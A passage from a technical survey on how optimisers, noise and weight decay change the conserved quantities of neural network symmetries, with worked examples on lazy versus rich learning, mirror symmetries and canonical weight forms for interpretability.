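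Momentum can also make a quantity oscillate when there is weight decay. The decay pulls a column sum towards zero, and the sum overshoots if $\eta\mu$ exceeds $(1-\sqrt\beta)^2$. For $\eta=0.1$ and $\mu=0.005$, $\eta\mu$ is 0.0005. This is below the threshold for $\beta=0.9$, which is 0.0026, but above the threshold for $\beta=0.99$, which is 0.000025. Kunin and colleagues observed this oscillation in VGG-16 with $\beta=0.99$.

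One can also take the small-step limit so that the weights keep their inertia. Marcotte and colleagues report from their earlier work that the conserved quantities then depend on time and on the velocity of the weights, and that there are generally fewer of them. With the rotation of two hidden units, for example, the inner product of the rotation's generator with the velocity shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the friction, so multiplying it by an exponential that grows at the same rate gives a constant. This constant is zero if the weights start at rest.

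### Adam

Adam, the optimiser used to train most large language models, divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. This rescaling turns the update away from the gradient's direction, so the update is generally no longer perpendicular to the generator.

Marcotte and colleagues study a simplified version without the running averages, in which every weight moves at the same speed, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. In the two-weight network, $|u|-|v|$ stays constant instead of $u^2-v^2$. Starting from $(2,1)$, both weights fall by the same amount at every step and approach $(1.618,\,0.618)$. The balancedness $u^2-v^2$ falls from 3 to about 2.236, even with very small steps.

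This replacement does not extend to larger layers. In numerical tests, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantities for attention layers or for two-layer linear networks with more than one input, output or hidden unit. Sign steps also change softmax column sums. For example, if the gradients for one column are $-0.9$, $0.6$ and $0.3$, they sum to zero, so a plain gradient step preserves the column sum, but their signs sum to 1, so a sign step lowers it by $\eta$.

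The calculation does not cover full Adam's memory of past gradients or its different effective step size for each weight, but these features give no reason to expect the old quantities to be conserved again. For a network trained with Adam, it is safest to assume that the architecture's usual conserved quantities changed during training, even if the step size was small.

### Minibatch noise and its equilibrium

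Most training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The sampling noise does not by itself change the conserved quantities, because the loss on each batch has the same architectural symmetries as the full-dataset loss. Each batch gradient is therefore perpendicular to the generator, and the formula of Kunin and colleagues still holds exactly with the batch gradient as $g$.

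Noise does matter in combination with finite steps, because the formula contains squared gradients. The average squared batch gradient equals the squared average gradient plus the variance of the noise. Without noise, the drift stops when training reaches a minimum. With noise, it continues. (In an appendix, Kunin and colleagues also give a continuous-time formula for normalised weights in which the average gradient shortens the vector. The sign is wrong, since their discrete formula shows that both the average gradient and the noise lengthen it.)

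Suppose that in the two-weight network the input is always 1 and the label is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, with one example per step. The loss is lowest at $uv=1$, but even there each example gives an error of about $\pm0.5$, and the average squared error cannot fall below 0.25. At $\eta=0.1$, each step therefore shrinks the imbalance by at least 0.25% on average, halving it within about 280 steps. Training keeps fluctuating around $uv=1$, and from any two positive starting weights of moderate size it moves towards the balanced solution $(1,1)$.

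In larger networks, the noise balances the gradients but may leave the weights unbalanced. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ also divides the incoming gradient by $c$ and multiplies the outgoing one by $c$. If both gradients are noisy, their mean squares are equal at exactly one positive $c$. At that $c$, the drift of the balancedness is zero on average. Ziyin and co-authors call such a point a noise equilibrium.

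A linear neuron with 100 independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1 shows the difference. Let $w$ be its incoming weights, $v$ its single outgoing weight, and $s^2$ the variance of independent label noise. Near the minimum, the mean squared gradient is $100\,s^2v^2$ on the incoming side and $s^2\|w\|^2$ on the outgoing side. The equilibrium is at $\|w\|^2=100\,v^2$, so the noise drives the balancedness towards $99\,v^2$ rather than zero. At equilibrium, the balancedness depends on the data and the architecture instead of the starting weights. Reaching equilibrium takes many steps if the step size or the noise is small, and training may stop long before then.

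### The edge of stability

Near a minimum with curvature $c$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta c$. If $c$ is larger than $2/\eta$, the weights overshoot by more each time and cannot settle there. In the run with $\eta=0.8$, the threshold is 2.5 and the solution that gradient flow finds has curvature 3.606, so gradient descent had to end somewhere flatter.

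Larger networks often train for long periods with their largest curvature near $2/\eta$, which is called the edge of stability. The weights oscillate along the most curved direction without diverging. In 2025, Jeremy Cohen and co-authors proposed the central flow, which describes the smooth path the weights oscillate around. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) uses it to calculate how the conserved quantities change.

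The central flow averages the gradient over the oscillation. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the oscillation, it is

$$\dot\theta=-\eta\nabla L-\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla\langle H,\Sigma\rangle,$$

where one unit of time is one step, $\langle H,\Sigma\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the derivative treats $\Sigma$ as fixed. The second term pushes the weights towards lower curvature in the directions in which they oscillate. Away from the edge, $\Sigma$ is zero and ordinary gradient flow remains.

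For the two-weight network, the gradient term cancels as before, and the balancedness $h=u^2-v^2$ changes at the rate

$$\dot h=-2\eta\,(u^2\sigma_{vv}-v^2\sigma_{uu}),$$

where $\sigma_{uu}$ and $\sigma_{vv}$ are the variances of the oscillation in $u$ and in $v$. If the weights oscillate along a single direction with variance $\sigma^2$, this becomes

$$\dot h=-\eta\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{u^2+v^2}{S}\right)h,\qquad S=\sqrt{h^2+4(2uv-y)^2}.$$

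The factor in brackets is positive, so $h$ always moves towards zero during the oscillation. On the solution curve $uv=y$, the formula simplifies to $\dot h=-2\eta\sigma^2h$. This agrees with the exact one-step formula, because at the edge the oscillation produces a squared error of about $2\sigma^2/\eta$, and multiplying this by $\eta^2$ gives $2\eta\sigma^2$.

The imbalance usually stops short of zero because the process that shrinks it switches itself off. On the solution curve, the largest curvature is $\sqrt{h^2+4y^2}$, so reducing the imbalance also flattens the minimum. Once the curvature falls to $2/\eta$, the minimum is stable, the oscillation can die out, and $h$ then stays where it is. The condition for a stable endpoint gives the bound

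$$|h_\infty|\le 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta^2}-y^2},$$

provided that $1/\eta\ge|y|$. For $y=1$, the bound is 1.5 at $\eta=0.8$ and about 19.9 at $\eta=0.1$. A start with an imbalance of 3 is therefore affected in the first case, while in the second it is far below the bound and only the small drift of ordinary finite steps remains.

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis ran the central flow from three random starts with $y=1$ and step sizes of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.96. All three runs ended at the bound, which is about 0.97, 0.66 and 0.58 respectively. The drift measured directly at first contact with the edge matched the formula.

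In a larger network, not every neuron tends towards balance. In a ReLU network with three hidden neurons, the balancedness of some neurons rose and that of others fell, as the corresponding formula predicted. With two linear layers, even exactly balanced weights can become unbalanced, because the oscillation can be stronger on one side.

An oscillation along one direction breaks at most one independent combination of the conserved quantities at any moment. With three ReLU neurons, two combinations are constant at that moment. But which combination is broken changes during training. In an experiment with two linear layers and two hidden units, all three independent quantities had drifted by the end, and no fixed combination of them had stayed constant.

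These results come from tiny networks, and the ReLU formula holds only while the oscillation does not switch any neuron on or off for any training example. In the longer ReLU runs, this condition failed after fewer than ten steps. Two other papers from 2026, Medeiros's *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* and Hofmann's *The Map Behind the Flow*, analyse the discrete steps directly. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis say that this line of work tracks single balancedness values or whole-layer totals, while their own method identifies which combinations of a matrix of conserved quantities break.

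### Measured drift in larger networks

Marcotte and colleagues give a general bound for stochastic gradient descent without momentum or weight decay. For balancedness, the expected drift after $k$ steps is at most

$$G\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\eta_i^2,$$

where $\eta_i$ is the step size at step $i$ and $G$ is an upper bound on the average squared gradient. With a constant step size, the bound grows in proportion to $\eta^2k$. If the step size falls like $1/(i+1)$, the sum stays finite however long training lasts.

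They tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained ten models with different random seeds at each of several step sizes from 0.001 to 0.005. In the first residual block, they tracked the total balancedness between two consecutive convolutional layers, relative to its starting value. The drift was small and its slope was proportional to $\eta^2$, so a step size five times as large gave about 25 times the drift per step. They found the same scaling for the query-key quantity of one attention head in a transformer trained to classify film reviews. The ResNet runs lasted only 50 steps, which is too short to show what would happen over a full training run.

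Nguyen and Montúfar ran a longer test on a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The model had six layers with six attention heads each, and two of the layers used grouped-query attention. They trained it for 20,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent at a step size of 0.01, with no weight decay, dropout or gradient clipping.

For each head or group, they tracked the conserved difference between two matrices, such as $W_QW_Q^\top-W_KW_K^\top$, and, as a control, the sum of the same two matrices, which is not conserved. They divided both changes by the starting size of the matrices. If the difference drifts less than the sum, the two matrices changed together, as the conservation law requires, and the small drift is not just a result of the weights hardly moving.

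Many conserved quantities drifted less than their controls, most clearly those of the queries and keys. For the value and output matrices in two of the layers, this was true only for the first 5,000 steps. One of these layers used grouped-query attention and the other ordinary attention, so grouping alone does not explain why it stopped being true. The results are curves for one training run, with no summary figure for the drift.

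The factor $\eta^2k$ shows how different these experiments are:

| Experiment | Step size | Steps | $\eta^2k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcotte and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 50 | 0.00005 to 0.00125 |
| Nguyen and Montúfar, language model | 0.01 | 20,000 | 2 |
| Kunin and colleagues, VGG-16 | 0.1 | about 39,000 | about 390 |

The actual drift also depends on the gradients, which differ between networks, so the last column cannot be used to rank the measured results. But it shows that near-conservation over 50 small steps is weak evidence of near-conservation over a full run with a large step size.

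### Reading a network that someone else trained

Someone who downloads a trained network usually doesn't have its starting weights. If the network was trained with Adam, as most language models are, its final balancedness is not a reliable record of those weights. Long training with weight decay also makes the record less reliable, even with plain gradient descent. At the settings that leave 2% of the starting balancedness, a large remaining imbalance must come mainly from the gradients during training, unless the starting imbalance was enormous.

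Softmax column sums are the most dependable conserved quantities. After training without weight decay, whether by plain gradient descent or with momentum, they still equal their starting values. With plain gradient descent and a known decay schedule, one can recover the starting values by dividing out the decay, as long as the sums have not shrunk to the level of rounding errors. However, the sums carry no information about the predicted probabilities.

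If a network was trained briefly, with a small step size and no weight decay, its final balancedness supports a rough inference about its starting weights. A small step size alone is not enough, because the drift accumulates and the noise continues after the loss levels off. If the developer has released the initial weights, one can compare balancedness at the start and end of training directly, using the sum of the two sides as a control. Intermediate checkpoints would also show cases like the two layers in the Shakespeare model, where conservation held early in training and failed later.

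## How symmetries and starting weights shape the learned solution

Lucius Bushnaq, first author on *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, considers conserved quantities like balancedness mostly uninteresting, arguing that they only record where the weights started along a flat direction of the loss. In physics, conserved quantities carry a lot of information. A ball of gas with high energy and high angular momentum, for example, behaves very differently from one with little of either. But two networks that differ only by a symmetry behave the same. Knowing which one training produced may help with bookkeeping in calculations about training, but Bushnaq thinks it is of little use for understanding a model's internals.

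One reply to Bushnaq pointed out that networks can have extra symmetries that hold only locally and can appear or disappear during training. They arise from a dead neuron, a set of always-active neurons, or a breakpoint that can slide along a straight stretch of the function. Bushnaq had anticipated this. He noted that the coordinate along the flat direction of such a symmetry also stays constant while the weights remain in the region where the symmetry holds, and he doubted that its value would be any more interesting. However, which neurons are dead or always active can depend on what the network has learned, so the presence of a local symmetry can be informative even if the value of its coordinate is not.

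Another reply was that the gradient changes along an orbit, so equivalent networks can learn at very different speeds. The commenter recalled training networks of more than 100 layers without skip connections by first choosing the scales that made the total gradient smallest, but gave no figures. The commenter added that normalisation layers now have much the same effect. This reply comes closest to a real weakness in the objection, because different learning speeds can lead to different functions if more than one function fits the data.

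### A regression that remembers its starting weights

Take a model with two inputs, $f(x)=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. The only training example has input $(2,1)$ and label 2, so any coefficients with $2\beta_1+\beta_2=2$ fit it perfectly. Training starts from $v_1=v_2=0$ and $u_1=u_2=\sqrt\delta$, where the model outputs zero on every input, whatever the value of $\delta$. Rescaling turns any of these starting points into any other.

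With the error $r=2\beta_1+\beta_2-2$ and the loss $\tfrac12r^2$, gradient flow is

$$\dot u_i=-r\,x_i\,v_i,\qquad \dot v_i=-r\,x_i\,u_i,$$

and each $u_i^2-v_i^2$ keeps its starting value $\delta$. The same factor $-r$ appears in all four equations, so one can absorb it into a new time variable $s$ with $ds=-r\,dt$. Then $u_i$ changes at the rate $x_iv_i$ and $v_i$ at the rate $x_iu_i$, which gives

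$$u_i=\sqrt\delta\,\cosh(x_is),\qquad v_i=\sqrt\delta\,\sinh(x_is).$$

Multiplying the two and writing $c=2s$ gives

$$\beta_i=\frac{\delta}{2}\,\sinh(c\,x_i).$$

Training stops at the value of $c$ for which $2\beta_1+\beta_2=2$.

| $\delta$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Prediction on $(2,1)$ | Prediction on $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.049 | 2 | 0.049 |
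| 1 | 0.829 | 0.342 | 2 | 0.342 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 2 | 0.400 |

The reason is that $\delta$ sets how fast each coefficient can move. The coefficients change at the rates

$$\dot\beta_i=-r\,x_i\sqrt{\delta^2+4\beta_i^2}.$$

If $\delta$ is large, the square root is nearly the same for both coefficients throughout training, and they grow in proportion to their inputs, 2 to 1. If $\delta$ is small, the square root grows with the coefficient, so the larger coefficient also speeds up. At the end of the run with $\delta=0.01$, the square root is about 1.95 for $\beta_1$ and 0.10 for $\beta_2$.

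So the objection is wrong about training. The models start with the same function and fit the same data, but their conserved quantities lead to different outputs on an input such as $(0,1)$. No symmetry connects their final weights, because a symmetry would leave the function unchanged.

The objection still holds for a finished model, because one can rescale each pair of weights after training without changing the function. A model with coefficients $(0.975,\,0.049)$ can therefore have any balancedness, and computing it gives no further information about what the model does. The starting weights also affect the learned function only when the data do not determine it. With a second training example that has input $(0,1)$ and label 0.4, training would reach $(0.8,\,0.4)$ from every positive $\delta$, and the starting weights would affect only the path and speed of training.

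### Lazy and rich learning

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved this kind of model for any number of inputs. They write each coefficient as $\beta_i=p_i^2-q_i^2$ and start all the weights at the same value $\alpha$. The product $p_iq_i$ then stays at $\alpha^2$, and the solutions are those of the two-input example with $\delta=4\alpha^2$. They prove that, if training fits the data, it ends at the coefficients that minimise

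$$\sum_i\alpha^2\,q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac z2,$$

among all the coefficients that fit.

For small $z$, $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, so a large start leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is $(0.8,\,0.4)$ in the example. For large $z$, $q(z)$ grows only slightly faster than $|z|$, so as the start shrinks towards zero, training approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the example that is $(1,0)$, which ignores the second input. Minimising absolute values tends to produce sparse solutions, with many coefficients at zero, which helps if the true coefficients are sparse too. When only $r$ of $d$ true coefficients are nonzero, training from a small start needs a number of examples proportional to $r\log d$ to generalise, while training from a large start needs a number proportional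 to $d$.

Getting close to the sparse solution may require extremely small starting weights. Suppose the training input were $(1.1,\,1)$ instead of $(2,1)$, with the same label. Even with $\delta$ at one millionth, training ends near $(1.49,\,0.36)$, still far from the sparse solution $(1.82,\,0)$. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the starting weights may have to be exponentially small, and suggest that this is why the limit has been hard to show in experiments. With three or more layers of weights, the learned solution approaches the sparse one much faster as the starting weights shrink.

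The large-start case is an example of lazy learning, in which the network's output changes but its features hardly change. Researchers usually measure this with the tangent kernel. For two inputs, the kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights, and it determines how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. In lazy learning, the kernel stays almost constant, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In rich learning, the kernel changes and the features adapt to the data. The difference matters for interpretability because the hidden features of a very lazy network are mostly the random ones it started with.

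When the starting weights are uneven, the size of a coefficient in a lazy solution can be misleading. For the same training input $(2,1)$, if the conserved quantity is 100 for the first coefficient and 400 for the second, training ends at about $(0.5,\,1)$. The second coefficient is larger only because of the starting weights, so its size is not a sign of importance. If the two values are 0.0001 and 0.0004 instead, the result is about $(0.99,\,0.02)$, so the unevenness barely matters. Woodworth and colleagues prove the general result that the relative sizes of the starting weights affect the solution in the lazy limit but not in the rich one.

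Their matrix experiment shows the same contrast. They generated $10\times10$ matrices of rank one, revealed 60 of the 100 entries, and trained a product $UV^\top$ to match those. Training recovered the hidden entries when the random initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the model fitted every revealed entry, but its predictions for the hidden ones stayed at their initial values.

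In another experiment, ReLU networks with 5,000 hidden units were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the usual starting weights multiplied by a factor $\alpha$. Every network reached 100% accuracy on the training images. The test error was about 1.4% for $\alpha\le2$ and about 2.4% for $\alpha\ge50$. Training only the output layer, with random hidden features, gave 2.7%, so training the hidden layer helped very little when the starting weights were large. A deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. In both cases the standard start, $\alpha=1$, was close to where lazy learning begins.

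These two experiments are better evidence for the lazy-rich contrast than for a role for conserved quantities. Multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies each neuron's balancedness by $\alpha^2$, but it also changes the starting function, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancedness. Isolating it requires moving the starting weights along an orbit, which changes the balancedness but not the function.

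### Which layer learns first

The simplest model in *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) is a single linear neuron, $f(x)=a\,(w\cdot x)$, with incoming weights $w$ and one outgoing weight $a$. The gradient for $w$ is proportional to $a$, and the gradient for $a$ grows with $w$. In what the paper calls an upstream start, the outgoing weight is much larger, so the incoming weights learn faster. In a downstream start, the incoming weights are much larger, so the outgoing weight learns faster.

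The same training example, input $(2,1)$ with label 2, shows how much this can matter. In both cases below, the starting coefficients $aw$ are $(0,\,0.01)$.

- From $a=10$ and $w=(0,\,0.001)$, the incoming weights do nearly all the learning. They move in the direction of the input, and training ends near $(0.80,\,0.41)$.
- From $a=0.001$ and $w=(0,\,10)$, the outgoing weight does nearly all the learning. The direction of $w$ hardly changes, and training ends near $(0,\,2)$.

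On the input $(0,1)$, the first model predicts about 0.41 and the second about 2. Kunin and colleagues prove that, in general, training balances finding small coefficients against preserving the starting direction, and that the conserved quantity determines this balance. A more downstream start preserves more of the starting direction.

In linear networks, fast rich learning requires a balanced start. An upstream start of the single neuron is lazy. A downstream start is lazy at first and, if the fixed direction cannot fit the data, turns rich after a delay. With several hidden units and several outputs, the outcome also depends on the widths of the layers. The analysis becomes much simpler if the whole balancedness matrix is a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity, and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) includes an algorithm for producing such starts. It splits each singular value $S$ of the product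 of the two matrices into factors

$$s_2=\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{\lambda^2+4S^2}+\lambda}{2}},\qquad s_1=\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{\lambda^2+4S^2}-\lambda}{2}},$$

so that $s_1s_2=S$ and $s_2^2-s_1^2=\lambda$. For $S=1$ and $\lambda=3$, the factors are 1.817 and 0.550, the endpoint of the two-weight network that started from $(2,1)$. For starts of this kind, Kunin and colleagues show that the singular values of the learned map follow the same rule as the coefficients in Woodworth's model. A $\lambda$ near zero favours a small sum of singular values, and therefore low rank.

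ReLU networks behave differently because the direction of a neuron's incoming weights also determines which inputs it responds to. For a given error signal, this direction turns at a speed proportional to $|a|/\|w\|$. A neuron with $a=1$ and $\|w\|=0.1$ therefore turns 100 times as fast as one with $a=0.1$ and $\|w\|=1$, although the two can compute the same function. Upstream neurons, like the first, can quickly turn towards useful directions while the network's output is still close to zero. Downstream neurons, like the second, keep responding to nearly the same inputs as at the start, and training mostly adjusts how strongly each one contributes.

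Kunin and colleagues tested this by training a wide ReLU network to imitate a narrow one, varying the overall size of the starting weights separately from the balance between layers. With two inputs and small starting weights, the neurons of upstream networks lined up closely with those of the narrow network, but the neurons of downstream networks did not. With 100 inputs, upstream networks with small starting weights had the lowest test loss. Their weights moved very little, but which neurons fired on which inputs changed a great deal, so the distance the weights travel is a poor measure of how much a network has learned.

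Four further experiments used more ordinary tasks. The researchers divided the first layer's starting weights by a factor. In models without normalisation, they also multiplied the last layer's starting weights by the same factor to keep the network's starting function unchanged.

- On an image task, the change increased or reduced the movement of the tangent kernel early in training.
- In convolutional image classifiers, filters in the first layer often end up as edge detectors. Making that layer learn faster improved the match, and slowing it down made the match worse.
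- On an artificial task with a hierarchical structure, upstream starts needed fewer training examples.
- A one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic generalised much sooner after they shrank its starting embeddings, which make up less than 6% of its weights.

The filter experiment is the most direct evidence that the choice among equivalent starting weights can affect how interpretable a network becomes, at least if looking like an edge detector counts as interpretable. But the theory that explains this effect through conserved quantities covers only linear networks and networks with one hidden layer. Kunin and colleagues say their main open problem is extending it to deeper nonlinear networks, and their calculation leaves out finite steps and gradient noise, which both change the balancedness. The experiments therefore show that the starting weights matter in realistic training,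 but not that this effect requires a quantity to stay constant.

A network's width and the factor that multiplies its output also influence whether it learns lazily. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) explains that, as width grows, scaling the output weights by one over the square root of the width leads to lazy learning, while scaling them by one over the width leads to rich learning. It illustrates the effect of the output factor with 200 ReLU neurons that learn to imitate three. With a factor of 0.1, the neurons grew and clustered around the three target directions. With a factor of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss fell. The paper also points to recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained rather than random weights, so if this evidence holds, a fine-tuned model mostly reuses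 the features of the original model.

### Mirror symmetries and simpler solutions

Symmetries can also shape the learned function without any conserved quantity. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) studies mirror symmetries, in which reflecting the weights across a fixed plane (or lower-dimensional subspace) through the origin never changes the loss. Swapping two neurons is one such reflection, across the subspace where the two neurons are identical.

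When the weights are on the mirror, the gradient must point along it. Any component perpendicular to the mirror would have to equal its own reflection, which points the opposite way, so it must be zero. Gradient descent that reaches the mirror exactly can therefore never leave it, whichever examples it trains on. Ziyin proves that weight decay and gradient noise can both draw the weights towards the mirror.

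Weight decay does so because projecting the weights onto the mirror always makes them smaller. The two-weight network shows that a moderate decay can be enough. Its loss with decay is

$$\tfrac12(uv-y)^2+\gamma(u^2+v^2).$$

Splitting a weight $z$ into a product $uv$ lets weight decay set it exactly to zero. For a given $z$, the smallest possible value of $u^2+v^2$ is $2|z|$, reached when $u$ and $v$ have equal size. The best product therefore minimises $\tfrac12(z-y)^2+2\gamma|z|$. For positive $y$, this product is $y-2\gamma$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. With $y=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, both weights are zero. A single weight $z$ with the penalty $\gamma z^2$ would only shrink to $1/(1+2\gamma)=0.5$, and no finite $\gamma$ would bring it to zero.

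This also limits how long the starting weights affect the regression example. With the same penalty on its four weights and $\gamma=0.01$, the best coefficients are $(0.995,\,0)$ for any starting $\delta$. A run with a large starting $\delta$ first fits the data near $(0.8,\,0.4)$, then moves slowly to the sparse solution as the decay shrinks $\delta$. The effect of the starting weights on the final solution therefore depends on when training stops.

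Gradient noise can also move weights towards the mirror, even when the average gradient points away from it. Close to the mirror, each step multiplies the distance from it by a factor that depends on the batch. Suppose the factor is 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average is 1.05, so gradient descent on the full dataset would move away from the mirror. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by $1.6\times0.5=0.8$, so after 100 steps, half of each kind, the distance is about 0.00001 of its starting value. In general, the distance shrinks if the average logarithm of the factor is negative. A large step size or noisy data makes this more likely, and Ziyin notes that optimisers like Adam can also converge to points on the mirror. Unlike the noise equilibrium for balancedness, which selects among weights that compute the same function, this effect changes the function the network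 computes.

Each common symmetry has its own kind of simple solution:

| Symmetry | Solution on the mirror |
|---|---|
| Rescaling by positive and negative factors | incoming and outgoing weights both zero |
| Rotation of the units between two linear layers | weight matrices of lower rank |
| Permutation | two or more identical neurons |

ReLU neurons can be rescaled only by positive factors, so this rescaling does not give a mirror symmetry in Ziyin's sense. The weight decay argument still works for them because it relies only on rescaling to make the incoming and outgoing weights equally large.

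Ziyin's experiments cover all three rows. In a linear regression on noisy data, ordinary coefficients did not become sparse at any step size. When each coefficient was a product of two weights, the solutions became sparser as the step size grew, even without weight decay. In a factorisation of 200-dimensional matrices, strong noise led to lower rank. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the neurons of the second-to-last layer formed blocks that fired almost in unison. Such blocks were rare without weight decay.

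The blocks would make networks easier to interpret, since one could describe each block as a single unit. But the ResNet comparison varies the weight decay and not the permutation symmetry, so it cannot show that the symmetry causes the blocks. In a ten-class classifier, neurons in that layer might also fire together because they help detect the same class. The theorem doesn't settle the cause either. It guarantees a symmetric solution when the decay is strong enough, but a strong enough decay would also erase most of what a network had learned. Whether the usual settings reach the threshold depends on how much breaking the symmetry lowers the training loss.

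### Breaking a symmetry, or building the network without it

Training from small weights starts close to many mirrors at once, and to learn anything the network has to move away from some of them. This is symmetry breaking. In the two-weight network with decay, let both weights equal a small number $s$. Then

$$\dot s=(y-2\gamma-s^2)\,s,$$

so $s$ at first grows exponentially at the rate $y-2\gamma$ if this is positive, and otherwise dies out. The signal in the data has to exceed the same threshold as before. Stronger signals also break out sooner. Without decay, growing a hundredfold from near zero takes about 4.6 units of time for $y=1$ and 1.5 for $y=3$.

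Larger linear networks can learn in stages for this reason. Simon and colleagues describe how Saxe and co-authors in 2014 exactly solved the training of deep linear networks for uncorrelated inputs and starting weights aligned with the task. The network learns the strongest component of the relation between inputs and outputs first, then the next strongest, so its effective rank rises step by step. Small starting weights, greater depth, noise and weight decay all strengthen this tendency. Someone who interprets such a network early in training will find a simpler function than the one it ends with.

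Neurons that start out identical never separate, so training cannot break the permutation symmetry between them. If they start with even a tiny random difference, it can grow. Random starting weights are therefore necessary, and chance partly determines which neuron takes on which role.

A more decisive test of whether symmetry causes these effects is to remove it and train again. Ziyin tried this on the matrix factorisation by adding residual connections, and the model then stayed at full rank at every noise level. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the residual connections only move the symmetry to shifted coordinates. If the two factors are $I+U$ and $I+W$, replacing them with $(I+U)R$ and $R^\top(I+W)$, for any rotation $R$, still leaves the product unchanged. Small values of $U$ and $W$ now correspond to factors near the identity, far from any low-rank matrix, and this alone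 could explain the full rank.

Ziyin also links symmetry to loss of plasticity, the declining ability of some networks to learn new tasks after training on earlier ones. If one task has pushed part of a network onto a mirror, gradient descent cannot move it off for the next task. In a sequence of linear regression tasks, a model with rescaling symmetry lost plasticity and an ordinary linear model did not. Adding noise directly to the gradient fixed the problem, as did adding a small fixed random number to every weight before using it. By themselves, these random offsets only shift the mirror, as the residual connections do. They remove the trap when there is also weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero and therefore off the shifted mirror.

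One can also add a symmetry on purpose to get this effect. Writing a weight as a product of two trainable numbers and applying weight decay to both pushes the product toward zero, while the model can still represent the same functions. Ziyin proposes this as a general way to impose sparsity or similar constraints with ordinary gradient descent, and applies it to ResNet-18.

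## Rewriting weights in a standard form so that they can be read

Moving trained weights anywhere on their orbit does not change what the network does. Anyone who reads the weights directly therefore has to separate the properties that the function requires from those that result from the starting weights and the optimiser. One way is to study only combinations of weights that no symmetry changes. For a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight $w$ and one outgoing weight $v$, the product $wv$ and the sign of $w$ determine its function. The other way is to choose a canonical form, which is one representative from each orbit, such as the pair $(w,v)$ with $|w|=|v|$. This replaces both $(4,1)$ and $(200,\,0.02)$ with $(2,2)$.

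Invariant combinations avoid an arbitrary choice, but they can be much larger than the original matrices. In a model with a residual stream of width 4,096 and 128-dimensional heads, a head's query and key matrices together have about 1 million entries, while their product has 16.8 million. A canonical form keeps the network in its usual shape, so it still runs, but the weights it gives depend on the rule chosen. A tiny change in the original weights can also change the canonical form abruptly. For example, if the rule sorts neurons by size, two nearly tied neurons can swap places.

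### Reading attention through its products

Suppose that two attention heads read a stream with two dimensions. Their query and key matrices are

$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

in the first head, and

$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

in the second. The first head seems to keep the two stream coordinates apart, and the second seems to mix them. The $-3$ in the second key matrix might even suggest that the head avoids tokens with a large first coordinate. But $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the same diagonal matrix in both cases, with entries 3 and 1, so both heads give the score $3x_1y_1+x_2y_2$. The second head comes from the first by the change $\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$.

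This is why transformer analysis usually works with $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$. Elhage and co-authors described attention using these two products in 2021 and called them the QK and OV circuits. Theus and colleagues use them to compare heads across models. The products do not remove every ambiguity. Theus and colleagues point out that one head does the same as two heads that share its query-key product and divide its value-output product between them, say 30% and 70%. The number of heads that do a job therefore depends partly on how the same computation is divided among them, at least at those special weight settings.

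With rotary position encoding, the query-key product also depends on the distance $\tau$, but one does not have to store a matrix for every distance. For each rotary plane $p$, let $Q_p$ and $K_p$ be the two rows of the query and key matrices that belong to it, let $\omega_p$ be its speed, and let $J$ be a quarter turn. The score is then

$$\sum_p\Bigl(\cos(\omega_p\tau)\;x^\top Q_p^\top K_p\,y+\sin(\omega_p\tau)\;x^\top Q_p^\top J K_p\,y\Bigr),$$

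with the sign of the second term depending on the direction of rotation. A head with 64 planes thus has 128 invariant matrices, each of rank at most two.

One can also describe a network by its outputs on a fixed list of test inputs instead of its weights, since no parameter symmetry changes these outputs. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that for a network with $q$ weights and a smooth (analytic) activation function, the outputs on almost any $2q+1$ inputs determine the whole function. For ReLU networks no finite list is enough, because two networks can agree on every test input and still differ by a narrow bump between them. Recording the hidden activations as well reduces the number of inputs needed to slightly more than the width of the widest layer, for suitable activation functions and almost all weights. But this record also determines the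 weights, so it depends on the order of the neurons.

### Balancing a layer and a head

For a ReLU layer, a natural canonical form sets every neuron's balancedness to zero:

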